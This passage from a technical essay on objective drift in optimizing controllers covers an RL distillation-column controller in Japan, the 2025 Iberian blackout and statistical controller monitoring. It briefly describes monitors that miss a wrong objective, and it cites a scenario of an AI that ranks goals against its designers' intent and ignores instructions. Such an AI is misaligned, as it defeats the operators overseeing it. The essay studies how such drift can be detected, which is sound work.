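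For the following six months, the controller recommended valve settings and operators typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. At one decision every 15 minutes, this would give them about 17,500 chances to compare its recommendations with their own judgement. This period was probably the best opportunity to find a wrong objective. If operators kept rejecting the same kind of move, such as cutting steam just before rain, engineers could ask what the operators cared about that the reward left out. The companies have not published how many recommendations the operators rejected, or why.

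Even after six months, closed-loop operation surprised the operators. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

One possible reason is that, according to the staff, the controller can operate both valves at the same time and a person can't. Operators who typed in the recommendations may therefore have made the moves one after the other, and they could leave out any that looked odd. If so, they first saw the controller's full behaviour when it took over. The hand-entry stage tested individual decisions well but may not have tested how they worked together.

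In their calls, the operators asked before using the off switch, and the run continued. ENEOS had defined success as at least 30 days entirely under AI control, so an operator who stopped the controller would have risked failing the test. That risk might make operators hesitate even if they had full authority to intervene.

### The results

The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, all the product met its specification, and the run ended for planned maintenance. Over roughly a year of testing, the controller kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, and Sakura reported in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

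The best-known result is a 40 percent reduction in steam compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's total. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) omits this qualification and reports a 40 percent cut in the column's steam consumption. The companies don't give the reduction in tonnes or describe a test that alternated between manual and AI control, as the cooling trials did daily. Differences in weather or feedstock may therefore have contributed to the reduction, though they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

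Accounts differ on whether the controller changed after the 2022 maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use, and Donepudi and colleagues say it resumed without retraining. But Yokogawa's interview article says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Perhaps the old model still worked and the team replaced it anyway.

Where to look for objective drift depends on whether the controller keeps learning after it is installed. Donepudi and colleagues describe the algorithm as constantly learning, but they also describe a procedure in which engineers train a model elsewhere and then install it. If the installed policy stays fixed, its balance of aims can't shift by itself. The plant or the price of steam could still change, and each new version could balance the aims differently.

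The current model keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, but the staff already want to tighten that to about 2 percent. They could notice how far the level strays because it is on their screens. Tighter control may require more steam or more valve movement, so the engineers will have to decide how much of each they can accept.

### Which protections respond to a slow change

Sakura said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restrict what the controller can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. The interlocks automatically block unsafe actions or shut equipment down. Operators can also switch the AI off, and the companies planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

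Suppose, with invented figures, that the product may contain up to 0.50 percent impurity. Engineers install a series of new versions, each of which saves a little more steam by separating the substances slightly less thoroughly:

| Version | Average impurity | Steam use, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.27% | 97 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 94 |
| 4 | 0.41% | 91 |

The impurity has doubled, leaving less room for a bad batch of feedstock, but every average is within the specification. The rule-based limits don't trigger because each valve position is ordinary. An alarm set at 0.50 percent doesn't sound, and the interlocks don't trip because nothing is dangerous. At this pace, the average would first exceed the specification in version 6. An engineer who compared each version only with the one before would see a small rise in impurity and a welcome saving, but comparing version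 4 with version 1 would make the change obvious.

The remaining safeguard is the off switch, which depends on somebody noticing a problem, as it did in the cooling trials. According to METI's casebook, the companies also built one system to display the state of the whole process and another to measure the controller's effect through performance indicators. They planned for a second AI to judge both in real time. Such indicators could reveal a slow change long before it crossed a limit, but only if they covered the neglected aim. An indicator of steam use alone would have improved with every version in the table. The companies have not published which indicators they chose or said whether they still use the system.

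### Going back to manual control

The staff told Yokogawa they were not worried about the AI because they could simply stop it and return to normal operation. At Yokkaichi, that means a person adjusts these two valves every 15 minutes, whereas in the cooling trials it meant handing control back to automatic rules.

Bainbridge's warning about lost skills therefore applies to the plant's fallback, manual control. The company automated the column partly because experienced staff were retiring, and an operator who joined after 2022 may never have controlled it by hand through a winter. ENEOS and Yokogawa have not reported how often operators now practise manual control, or how often they have stopped the controller since the first 35 days.

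If the 40 percent figure is right, having operators practice running the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month would raise the steam used to hold the level by less than 1 percent. It would also give engineers a small, regular comparison between the controller and a person.

Published accounts of the column don't give figures for equipment wear either. Yokogawa's *Reinforcement Learning AI Drives Chemical Processing* claims the technology extends equipment life by reducing overshoot, in which a measurement swings past its target. That is plausible for some equipment, but a controller may keep the level smoother by moving the valves more often. An operator who adjusts a valve every 15 minutes makes at most 96 moves a day, while a controller that acted every minute could make 1,440. The project included data-logging software, so an engineer could probably count the valve moves before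 and after January 2022.

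## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

A national grid has hundreds of power plants with their own controllers, whereas the controller at Yokkaichi runs two valves on one column. A grid can lack something it needs even while most of its plants do what their rules require. This contributed to the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. AI was not the cause. Investigators also found no sign of a cyber-attack, The Sun (Malaysia) reported.

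ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, most of them related to voltage. A Spanish government committee had published its own findings in June 2025.

### Voltage, reactive power and fixed power factor

Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). High voltage can damage equipment, so power plants have protection devices that disconnect the plants from the grid when the voltage rises too far.

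Alternating current carries two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does the useful work. Reactive power, measured in megavars (MVAr), moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. It delivers no net energy, but it affects the voltage. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A power line does both, and its net supply is roughly

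$$Q_{\text{line}}=BV^2-XI^2,$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ is the current, and $B$ and $X$ are constants of the line. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one supplies it, so the voltage tends to rise when demand is low, as it was on that mild spring Monday.

A plant that controls voltage absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises. A plant with a fixed power factor ignores the voltage and absorbs a constant proportion of its own output:

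$$Q=kP,$$

where $P$ is its active power. At a power factor of 0.98, the limit in the Spanish rules, $k$ is about 0.2. A solar plant generating 100 MW would then absorb 20 MVAr. If its output fell to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10, even if the voltage was already too high.

Large conventional plants in Spain had to control voltage, while renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor. The American electricity research institute EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability.

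### From the first oscillation to the collapse

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Voltage and frequency start to swing about every 1.6 seconds, for nearly five minutes |
| 12:04–12:11 | Operators connect five more lines, arrange lower exports to France and fix the flow on a direct-current link to France at 1,000 MW |
| 12:19 | A slower swing begins, about every five seconds, and lasts just over three minutes |
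| 12:19–12:28 | Operators connect two more lines, arrange further export cuts and order another power plant to start |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise across the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
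| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link, the last connection to France, stops |

Operators had to stop the oscillations because they can break up a grid if they grow. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel traced the first oscillation to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. Following a protocol agreed with France, the operators connected lines and reduced exports, and the oscillations died away. But these measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, calls the overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage stability the direct cause.

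The voltage repeatedly dipped during the swings, so the operators disconnected eight shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, to raise it. When the voltage climbed afterwards, they reconnected five. By 12:30 it was between 410 and 420 kV and falling, so the situation seemed to be improving.

Two minutes later the voltage began to climb steadily. At one substation it went from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. About 500 MW of large renewable generation had reduced its output, partly because of changes in the export schedule, and so absorbed less reactive power. Meanwhile, 42 percent of the reactor capacity was still disconnected. Operators had to switch each reactor by hand, and they did not have time.

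### How the local rules interacted

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the nearby lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Let $a$ be the rise in voltage for each megawatt lost, and $b$ the number of megawatts that disconnect for each further kilovolt. An initial loss $\Delta P$ then grows to

$$\Delta P\,(1+ab+(ab)^2+\cdots)=\frac{\Delta P}{1-ab}$$

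if $ab$ is less than 1, and keeps growing if it is not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing 100 MW raises the voltage by 1 kV. If each extra kilovolt disconnects 50 MW, successive losses shrink from 100 to 50 to 25 MW and so on, for a total of 200 MW. If each extra kilovolt disconnects 150 MW, the losses grow from 100 to 150 to 225 MW, and the cascade continues until there is little left to disconnect. At 410 kV few plants are close to their disconnection threshold, so $b$ is small. As the voltage approaches the thresholds, $b$ rises steeply and the same disturbance becomes far more dangerous.

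**Protection settings** made $b$ larger. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Many plants' settings differed from the requirements, so the grid company could not have worked out $b$ from the rulebook.

When the protection device on the transformer near Granada disconnected the plants, the transmission side was at only about 418 kV, well within the limit. The transformer's owner said the device had correctly detected more than 242 kV on the other side, where the normal voltage is 220 kV. But recordings the owner later supplied showed lower voltages, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025). The committee thought the device might have acted too early. The device also appeared to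 disconnect the plants immediately, although they were supposed to withstand a brief overvoltage.

**Market schedules** caused sudden changes in output. Since March 2025, companies had been able to trade electricity in 15-minute periods during the day, and solar plants can respond to a new price almost instantly. Between 10:30 and 11:10 that morning, solar output fell while the voltage rose, although the sun was getting higher and the weather had not changed. The committee considers the price, about minus 10 euros per megawatt-hour, the most plausible explanation for the fall in output. Plant owners had a good reason to stop selling at a loss, but the price did not include the effect on voltage.

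Operators could cause the same problem themselves. Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout* points out that when they limited renewable output that morning to avoid overloading lines, they also lost some of the plants' reactive support.

Even the emergency measures followed rules that did not suit the situation. The direct-current link kept exporting about 1,000 MW to France while Spain was running out of power, because operators had fixed its flow to damp the swings. In its usual mode, the link could have reversed its flow, a difference of up to 3,000 MW. The committee doubted that this would have prevented the collapse, since high voltage would have kept disconnecting plants. Automatic systems also cut off customers when the frequency fell, as designed, which reduced the load on the lines and probably raised the voltage further.

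### What the control rooms could see

The operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, had signs of trouble all morning. Voltages were unusually variable from about 9:00, and more so from 10:30. Other companies contacted the control room to ask about the variation. But the voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:30, so an operator who compared each reading with its upper limit would have found nothing wrong.

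How the voltage responded was more revealing than its level. EPRI describes the voltage as oversensitive to changes in generation, exchanges with neighbouring countries and the operators' own actions. An engineer could have measured this sensitivity by dividing each change in voltage by the accompanying change in power and comparing the result with those from earlier weeks.

FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had lost their alarms. The Spanish operators' instruments were working, but they did not cover several things that mattered:

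- **Reactive support.** Operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power that generators should have absorbed and what they did absorb, pv magazine reports.
- **Small solar installations.** Grid companies could not monitor most systems below 1 MW, such as those on rooftops. In the last minute before the Granada trip, the net load on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because such systems were disconnecting.
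- **Shared connections.** Dozens of plants with different owners may reach the grid through one privately owned transformer. Several generators told the committee that they did not know the voltage readings or settings of the equipment they shared.

The missing display of reactive support mattered because the operators were relying on a few conventional plants to control voltage. One that they had scheduled in the south broke down on the evening of 27 April. They ran a replacement only until 9:00 because they judged the remaining plants would be enough. At 12:30 Spain had 11 thermal plants with a duty to control voltage, fewer than on any earlier day that year.

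Several of the 11 absorbed too little reactive power, and some supplied it, which made the problem worse. The plant in the south absorbed an amount that seemed unrelated to the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) includes a graph showing a gap between the required and measured reactive power of large plants in the centre and south-west.

The rule was loose. An engineering professor told Science Media Centre Spain that a plant complied if it met its reactive power target in at least 75 percent of hourly samples. Plants that fell short faced no financial penalty, and hourly samples can't show whether a plant responded during a particular minute.

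Much of the event did not meet official thresholds, even when it was assessed afterwards. Europe's grid companies classify incidents on a common scale. According to the section of the panel's report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), none of the swings met any criterion on that scale. The high voltage in Spain did not count as a voltage violation either, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30. The event qualified as a blackout only after the grid had collapsed.

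### Who was responsible

The panel's report assigns no liability. It leaves that to national authorities.

In a statement on the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail", and blamed the two oscillations, incorrect disconnections and generators that controlled voltage less than the rules required. In its own report on the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) explains that it had assumed in its planning that generators would comply, and stresses that the first disconnections were in local networks that it does not manage, when the voltage on its own grid was within limits.

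The electricity companies blame Red Eléctrica. Their association, aelēc, commissioned a report from the consultancy Compass Lexecon and the research institute INESC TEC. According to Strategic Energy, the report's main conclusion is that the blackout resulted from too little capacity to absorb reactive power, combined with Red Eléctrica's poor operation of the system.

The government committee concluded that the grid lacked enough voltage control, that several conventional plants had not responded properly, and that some plants had probably disconnected too early.

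These positions are partly compatible. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica could have provided more by scheduling another plant, or the generators by responding as required. The simulations do not show who had the greater duty. In either case, the assumption that generators would comply was a weak point, because operators had no live measurement to test it.

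The panel also tested whether a lack of inertia was to blame, as some commentators had claimed. Inertia is the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

### How far this resembles a wrong objective

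A solar plant owner who responds to prices is maximizing revenue. In the notation of section 1, revenue is in $\ell$, the required power factor is a constraint in $g$, and grid voltage is in neither. The plant's operator could check the price, the output and the power factor and find all three correct. The mismatch appeared only when many plants acted together.

The blackout also fits the gradual definition of objective drift better than its final minute suggests. Renewables supplied 82 percent of Spain's generation at 12:30 that day. The fixed power factor rule presumably did little harm when their share was small and conventional plants did most of the voltage control, but the rule stayed the same as the grid changed.

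No single operator could have observed the whole problem in the few minutes available. To piece it together, the committee sent 111 letters containing 770 requests for information, and some companies needed outside help to extract their own data.

The comparison is much weaker for the last phase, when better attention in the control room would hardly have helped. The first large disconnection came 57 seconds after the voltage began its final rise, and about 20 seconds later the grid could no longer be saved. Noticing the problem would have been more useful in the preceding months. Companies reported earlier voltage problems on 31 January, 19 March, and 22 and 24 April, and the committee found a similar oscillation from a year before.

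### What has changed

Spain updated its voltage control procedure on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, Strategic Energy reports. José Donoso, head of the Spanish solar association UNEF, told the outlet that full implementation would take several more months. Shortly before the update, EPRI reported that the system operator was due to start using renewable plants' voltage control in the last quarter of 2025. The new procedure addresses the mismatch, at least for the plants that take part. Red Eléctrica has also operated the grid with stricter safety margins since the blackout.

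Changes to monitoring appear to be mostly recommendations so far, which grid companies are free to ignore. The panel recommends that operators see their reserves of reactive power in real time, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that the recommendations cover rapid output changes, such as solar cuts after negative prices.

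The panel also wants grid companies to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. On the morning of the blackout, two installations near Zaragoza disconnected at about 11:10. Their owner said the voltage had been too low, while Red Eléctrica's readings showed about 425 kV, which is high. Nobody had time to resolve that disagreement before the blackout at 12:33, but a company that routinely investigated such cases could find faulty settings on an ordinary day.

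## Statistical monitoring of the controller itself

Red Eléctrica's operators had no live measurement of how well the power plants were controlling voltage. Engineers at a refinery or chemical plant can get a similar measurement for every controller on the site through control performance monitoring, in which software compares a controller's performance with what it could achieve or with its past performance. This monitoring can warn engineers when no alarm has sounded, because a controller can get steadily worse while every temperature and level stays within its alarm limits (section 5).

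### The Harris index

In 1989 the chemical engineer Thomas Harris proposed comparing the variation in a controlled quantity with the least variation that feedback could achieve. Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, explain the reasoning. When a disturbance reaches the process, the controller's correction takes some time to have any effect. No controller can remove the variation that appears during this delay, but in theory it could remove everything after it. The index is

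$$\eta=1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_y^2},\qquad \sigma_{\min}^2=(1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{b-1}^2)\,\sigma_a^2.$$

Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the controlled quantity around its setpoint, $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the new disturbance that arrives at each step, and $b$ is the delay in steps. The number $\psi_j$ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains $j$ steps after it arrives. A perfect controller has an index of 0, and a very poor one has an index close to 1.

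Suppose a controller adjusts a heater once a minute, and each adjustment takes two minutes to affect the temperature. New disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, and three quarters of each one remains a minute later. The minimum variance is then $(1+0.75^2)\times 0.4^2=0.25$, or a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the temperature actually varies with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the index is $1-0.25/1=0.75$, so better control could in theory remove three quarters of the variance. If a technician retunes the controller and the standard deviation falls to 0.6 °C, the index improves to about 0.31.

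Engineers who know the delay can estimate the index from ordinary operating records without disturbing the plant, which makes the index practical for sites with thousands of control loops.

A controller with an index near 0 may still be undesirable, because it may need to move its valve much more violently than the equipment can stand. The index leaves out wear, as does the objective of the invented chiller plant. Harris and Seppala describe variants of the index in which the engineer chooses a gentler response as the standard of comparison. They also point out that a loop can score 0 and still vary too much for the product. In that case the process itself needs changing.

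### A good score for the wrong target

The index measures variation around the setpoint, so it can't show whether the setpoint is right. The heater's controller could score equally well at 60 °C and at 80 °C, even if 80 °C ruined the product.

Tanks that absorb surges are a common example. When the flow into the tank jumps, its level should rise so that the flow to the next unit can change slowly. A controller that holds the level tightly would have an excellent Harris index, but it would defeat the purpose of the tank by passing every surge on. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, found level controllers hard to grade without knowing their objective. They assumed the purpose was to absorb surges and gave poor grades to controllers that passed on too much variation.

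In another reported case, a plant's environmental team tightened the packing around leaking valves to stop hydrocarbons escaping. Weeks later the operators complained that control had become sluggish, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again. A monitor of control performance would probably have recorded the loosening as an improvement, although the leaks presumably came back.

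The designers of a learned controller can build this blind spot into the monitoring as well. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, tested a controller on a simulated chemical plant. Its reward was

$$r=-\sum_i |y_i-y_i^*|,$$

where $y_i$ is a measurement and $y_i^*$ is its setpoint. A statistical model decides when the plant is in an abnormal state and brings in the learned part of the controller. It treats a state as abnormal if the expected reward is low. A plant that sits close to the wrong setpoints would therefore look normal to both the controller and its monitor.

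### Monitoring a predictive controller

Model predictive controllers need different measures because, by design, they often push some variables to their limits and let others vary. Desborough and Miller write that minimum variance has "virtually no relevance" to a controller whose purpose is constrained optimization.

Engineers can instead compare the controller's predictions with what happens. If it predicts that a greenhouse will reach 24 °C in half an hour and the temperature reaches 26 °C, its model may be out of date. *Performance Assessment of Predictive Control* (Domański, 2020) surveys many statistical tests of this kind. Like the tests of a model's predicted effects in section 7, these tests check the process model and not the objective.

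The time a controller spends at its limits is also informative. Operators can narrow the range allowed for each variable, and if they narrow enough of these ranges, the controller has nothing left to optimize. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30 percent of predictive controllers were switched off, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective in this way. Honeywell sells software that estimates the cost of such restrictions and shows how they differ between shifts. *Model predictive control monitoring using multivariate statistics* (2008), by AlGhazzawi and Lennox, presents charts that help non-specialists spot abnormal behaviour, including inappropriate intervention by operators.

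But an operator's restriction may be a sensible response to a poor objective. In the chiller plant, an operator tired of the constant switching might require at least two chillers to stay on. The software would report a loss of savings, and an engineer might remove the restriction without asking why it was there. Like rejected recommendations at Yokkaichi (section 8), a restriction that several shifts keep imposing may point to something missing from the objective.

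Engineers can also check whether a controller delivers the expected benefit. Some methods in Domański's survey do this by comparing the expected value of the controller's objective with its actual value. He points out that vendors rarely let customers see that part of the software, so engineers usually have to rely on outside measurements.

Modén and Lundh, of the automation company ABB, proposed such an outside measure in 2013:

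$$P=\sum_i f_i z_i-\sum_j c_j p_j.$$

Here $z_i$ is a rate of production or consumption, and $f_i$ is its value per unit, which is negative for a cost. The second sum subtracts the cost of broken limits, where $p_j$ is how often the plant breaks limit $j$ and $c_j$ is what that costs. In their invented example, production falls from 1 to 0.91 and the plant breaks its quality limit 2.6 percent of the time instead of 0.8 percent. The profit measure falls from 3.21 to 2.85, below the required 2.90, so the software notifies somebody.

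They also work out when a slow decline justifies the cost of updating the controller's model. If the loss grows steadily, the best time to update is when the accumulated loss equals the cost of the update. Suppose an update costs 20,000 euros and the daily loss grows by 4 euros each day. After 100 days the accumulated loss is $4\times100^2/2=20{,}000$ euros, and the plant is losing 400 euros a day. The plant would spend too much on updates if it acted earlier and lose too much to the decline if it acted later.

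For the chiller plant, the profit measure depends entirely on its list of prices. If the list includes only electricity, the controller seems to be improving, but if it also includes a price for each start, the total daily cost rises by 20 euros (section 1). Like the alarm list in section 5, the price list can expose an omission in the controller's objective only if it doesn't leave out the same thing.

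A rise of 20 euros in the total daily cost over 20 weeks would still be hard to see if the weather makes that cost vary with a standard deviation of 100 euros. The number of starts doubles over the same period, so counting them makes the change much easier to detect.

### A cumulative-sum chart of chiller starts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a control chart that adds up small departures from normal until they amount to something. For a quantity that should not rise, engineers calculate each day

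$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+x_n-\mu-K),$$

where $x_n$ is today's value, $\mu$ is the normal average and $K$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. The chart signals when $S_n$ exceeds a threshold $H$.

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the size of the change one wants to detect. A common choice is half a standard deviation, which suits a change of one standard deviation.

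In the chiller plant, the controller begins with an average of 4 starts a day, and the average rises by 0.2 each week. Suppose that the daily count has a standard deviation of 1, and that the engineer chooses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. Ignoring random variation, the chart develops like this:

| Day | Average starts per day | Added to the sum that day | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.20 | 0 | 0 |
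| 17 | 4.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 4.60 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 28 | 4.80 | 0.30 | 1.73 |
| 35 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 4.63 |
| 36 | 5.03 | 0.53 | 5.16 |

For the first 17 days the rise is smaller than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. The sum then grows faster and faster, and the chart signals on day 36, when the chillers are starting about five times a day. By then the plant has made 19 unnecessary starts, compared with 280 over the full 20 weeks. With random variation, the signal could easily come a week earlier or later.

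A simple alarm set at 7 starts a day would give false alarms about as rarely as this chart, but it would have only about a one-in-four chance of sounding by day 36.

**False alarms** are unavoidable, since an unlucky run of busy days can push the sum over the threshold without any real change. Statisticians measure how often this happens by the average run length, the average number of observations before a signal. A standard approximation for a chart of this type, with no real change, is

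$$\text{ARL}\approx\frac{e^{2kB}-2kB-1}{2k^2},\qquad B=h+1.166,$$

where $k$ and $h$ are the allowance and threshold in standard deviations. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, this gives about 940 days, or one false alarm every two and a half years. The chance of at least one during a 20-week period is roughly one in seven.

The average number of observations before a false alarm can mislead, because false alarms come irregularly. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, by the software company SigmaXL, gives an average of 370 observations for an ordinary control chart with limits at three standard deviations. When SigmaXL simulated a cumulative-sum chart tuned to the same average, half of the false alarms came within 255 observations.

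Noisier data makes the chart slower. If the engineer keeps the allowance and threshold at 0.5 and 5 standard deviations, the false-alarm rate stays the same, but the chart needs a larger change before it signals:

| Standard deviation of daily starts | Allowance | Threshold | Day of signal | Unnecessary starts by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 36 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 49 | 35 |
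| 2 | 1 | 10 | 61 | 54 |

The middle row uses the same variation as the alarm calculations in section 5. With that much variation, if the engineer left the settings at 0.5 and 5 starts, the chart would give a false alarm about every ten weeks, and the staff might soon ignore it.

These calculations ignore hot spells. To allow for them, the engineer could work out how many starts to expect at each outdoor temperature and chart the difference between actual and expected starts. The expected numbers have to come from a period when the controller was behaving well.

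### What the chart treats as normal

The chart measures change from $\mu$, so it can't detect a flaw that was already present when the engineer calculated $\mu$. If the controller had started the chillers 8 times a day from its first day, the engineer would probably have set the normal average at 8, and the chart would have raised no alarm for years. A better baseline would come from the old rule-based controller, using either records that predate the new controller or days when the old one still runs the plant.

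Engineers also have good reasons to update a baseline. A new chiller or tenant can permanently change the number of starts, and the old average would then cause constant false alarms. But frequent updating can hide a slow trend. Suppose the chart compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days. If daily starts rise by 0.2 each week, that average stays about 0.44 starts behind the current rate, which is less than the allowance of 0.5. Without random variation, the sum would stay at zero even when the chillers start 8 times a day. The moving average adapts to the drift, as an operator's sense of normal might (section 6).

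An engineer could avoid this by keeping the original baseline on a second chart and recording the reason for every change to the baseline on the first. If starts have doubled since the controller took over, the record should then identify the cause, such as a new tenant or chiller.

A retrained controller needs closer watching in its first days. Engineers can begin the sum partway to the threshold, which they call a head start. According to JMP, a maker of statistics software, this speeds up the response to an early problem and has little effect on a process that is behaving normally. Suppose a new version of the chiller controller immediately makes 5.5 starts a day. The chart would signal on the third day if the sum began at 2.5, rather than on the sixth if it began at zero.

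### Monitoring a controller that keeps changing

A learned controller may affect many quantities at once, so it can help to monitor them together. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a simulated heating network with five consumers. Every five minutes, a predictive controller with a neural network as its model chose the supply water temperature to minimize the cost of producing the heat.

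The researchers summarized each 12-hour period in eight numbers: the average and the variance of efficiency, cost, broken limits and total demand. They recorded 35 days of acceptable operation as a baseline, then measured how far each new period was from it:

$$T^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Here $z$ is the list of eight numbers, $\mu$ is the baseline average, and $\Sigma$ records how the numbers usually vary together. Including $\Sigma$ lets the monitor detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose demand and cost have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, $T^2$ is about 1. If demand is one standard deviation below average and cost is one above, $T^2$ is 20. A monitor of just these two numbers would normally have a threshold of about 6.

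The researchers set the threshold at 15.51 for eight numbers. If the data were bell-shaped, about 5 percent of normal periods would exceed this threshold, causing a false alarm roughly every ten days, so they acted only after three days of persistent violation. They acknowledge that their data didn't strictly follow a bell curve and call the threshold an informed heuristic.

The monitor detected all three changes it was tested on. In the first, the supply water was always a degree cooler than the controller's setpoint. In the second, demand moved slightly outside the range used to train the neural network, and in the third, it moved far outside that range.

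The distance has no direction, so it can also flag a period that is unexpectedly good. This could help with the problem described in section 7, that a missing limit looks like success. If the electricity used for the same amount of cooling fell unusually far, an engineer could ask what the controller had given up to achieve it.

In Mallick and colleagues' scheme, however, a signal triggers automatic retuning. Reinforcement learning adjusts penalties and safety margins added to the controller's original cost formula and limits. This brought the first two cases back within the threshold, with a slight loss of efficiency in the second. When retuning failed in the third case, the software reset the added terms to zero and updated the neural network.

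Responding to a suspicious change therefore alters what the controller optimizes. The penalties may well be sensible, but the plant's objective is no longer exactly the one its engineers approved. The engineers could track the added terms by logging and charting them. The eight numbers also omit wear on valves and pipes, so the retuning could increase wear without changing the distance.

### Choosing what to plot with hazard analysis

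For each of these charts, someone has to choose which quantities to track. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from safety engineering, offers a systematic way to choose them. It starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them, even when no component has failed.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI. In one scenario, an AI should pursue several goals but ranks them differently than its designers intended. In another, people believe an AI optimizes one thing when its reward describes something slightly different, and their tests don't distinguish between the two.

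Their framework doesn't cover a plant with an AI controller directly. They place the AI inside the process that people control, and leave automated AI controllers out of scope. In their ranking scenario the AI also ignores instructions that don't fit its priorities, whereas a chiller controller would hand over control as soon as an operator turned the switch. But one can treat the chillers and their optimizing controller together as the process that the operator supervises, and the four steps then go like this:

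1. **Losses and hazards.** The owner wants to avoid replacing the chillers years early. The hazard is that they start much more often than their expected life allows.
2. **Control structure.** The team draws who controls what, and what information comes back. The operator can return the plant to the baseline controller, and sees temperatures, energy use and alarms. Nothing in the drawing tells the operator about wear.
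3. **Unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe because somebody fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time. Here the operator might leave the optimizing controller running while it wears out the machines.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The team asks why that could happen. One answer is that the controller ranks energy above machine life and the operator has no way to see it.

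The second step is the most useful for choosing charts, because it exposes the missing information before anyone has to think of chiller starts. The team can then go through the owner's goals one by one and ask what the plant would look like if the controller ranked each of them too low:

| Goal | What would change if the controller neglected it | Quantity to chart |
|---|---|---|
| Long machine life | More starts and shorter runs | Starts per day, hours per run |
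| Spare cooling for a breakdown | Fewer chillers ready to start, less cold water in storage | Lowest reserve each day |
| Comfortable, dry air | Water close to its upper temperature limit for longer | Hours per day near the limit |
| Low energy use | More electricity for the same cooling and weather | Electricity per unit of cooling |

A team that used only the alarm list might miss the first row (section 5). STPA is more likely to find it because property damage is one of the losses it covers. But Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

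Charting everything is not a solution either, because each added chart brings more false alarms. Together, twenty independent charts with the settings used above would produce a false alarm about every seven weeks. That would be manageable if each alarm took a day to investigate, but two hundred charts would produce more than one a week.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend regular audits, because controls often decay while nothing seems to be wrong. For a chiller plant, an audit could redo the table above with the current owner and tenants, and check whether anyone still looks at the charts.

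### How widely plants use these methods

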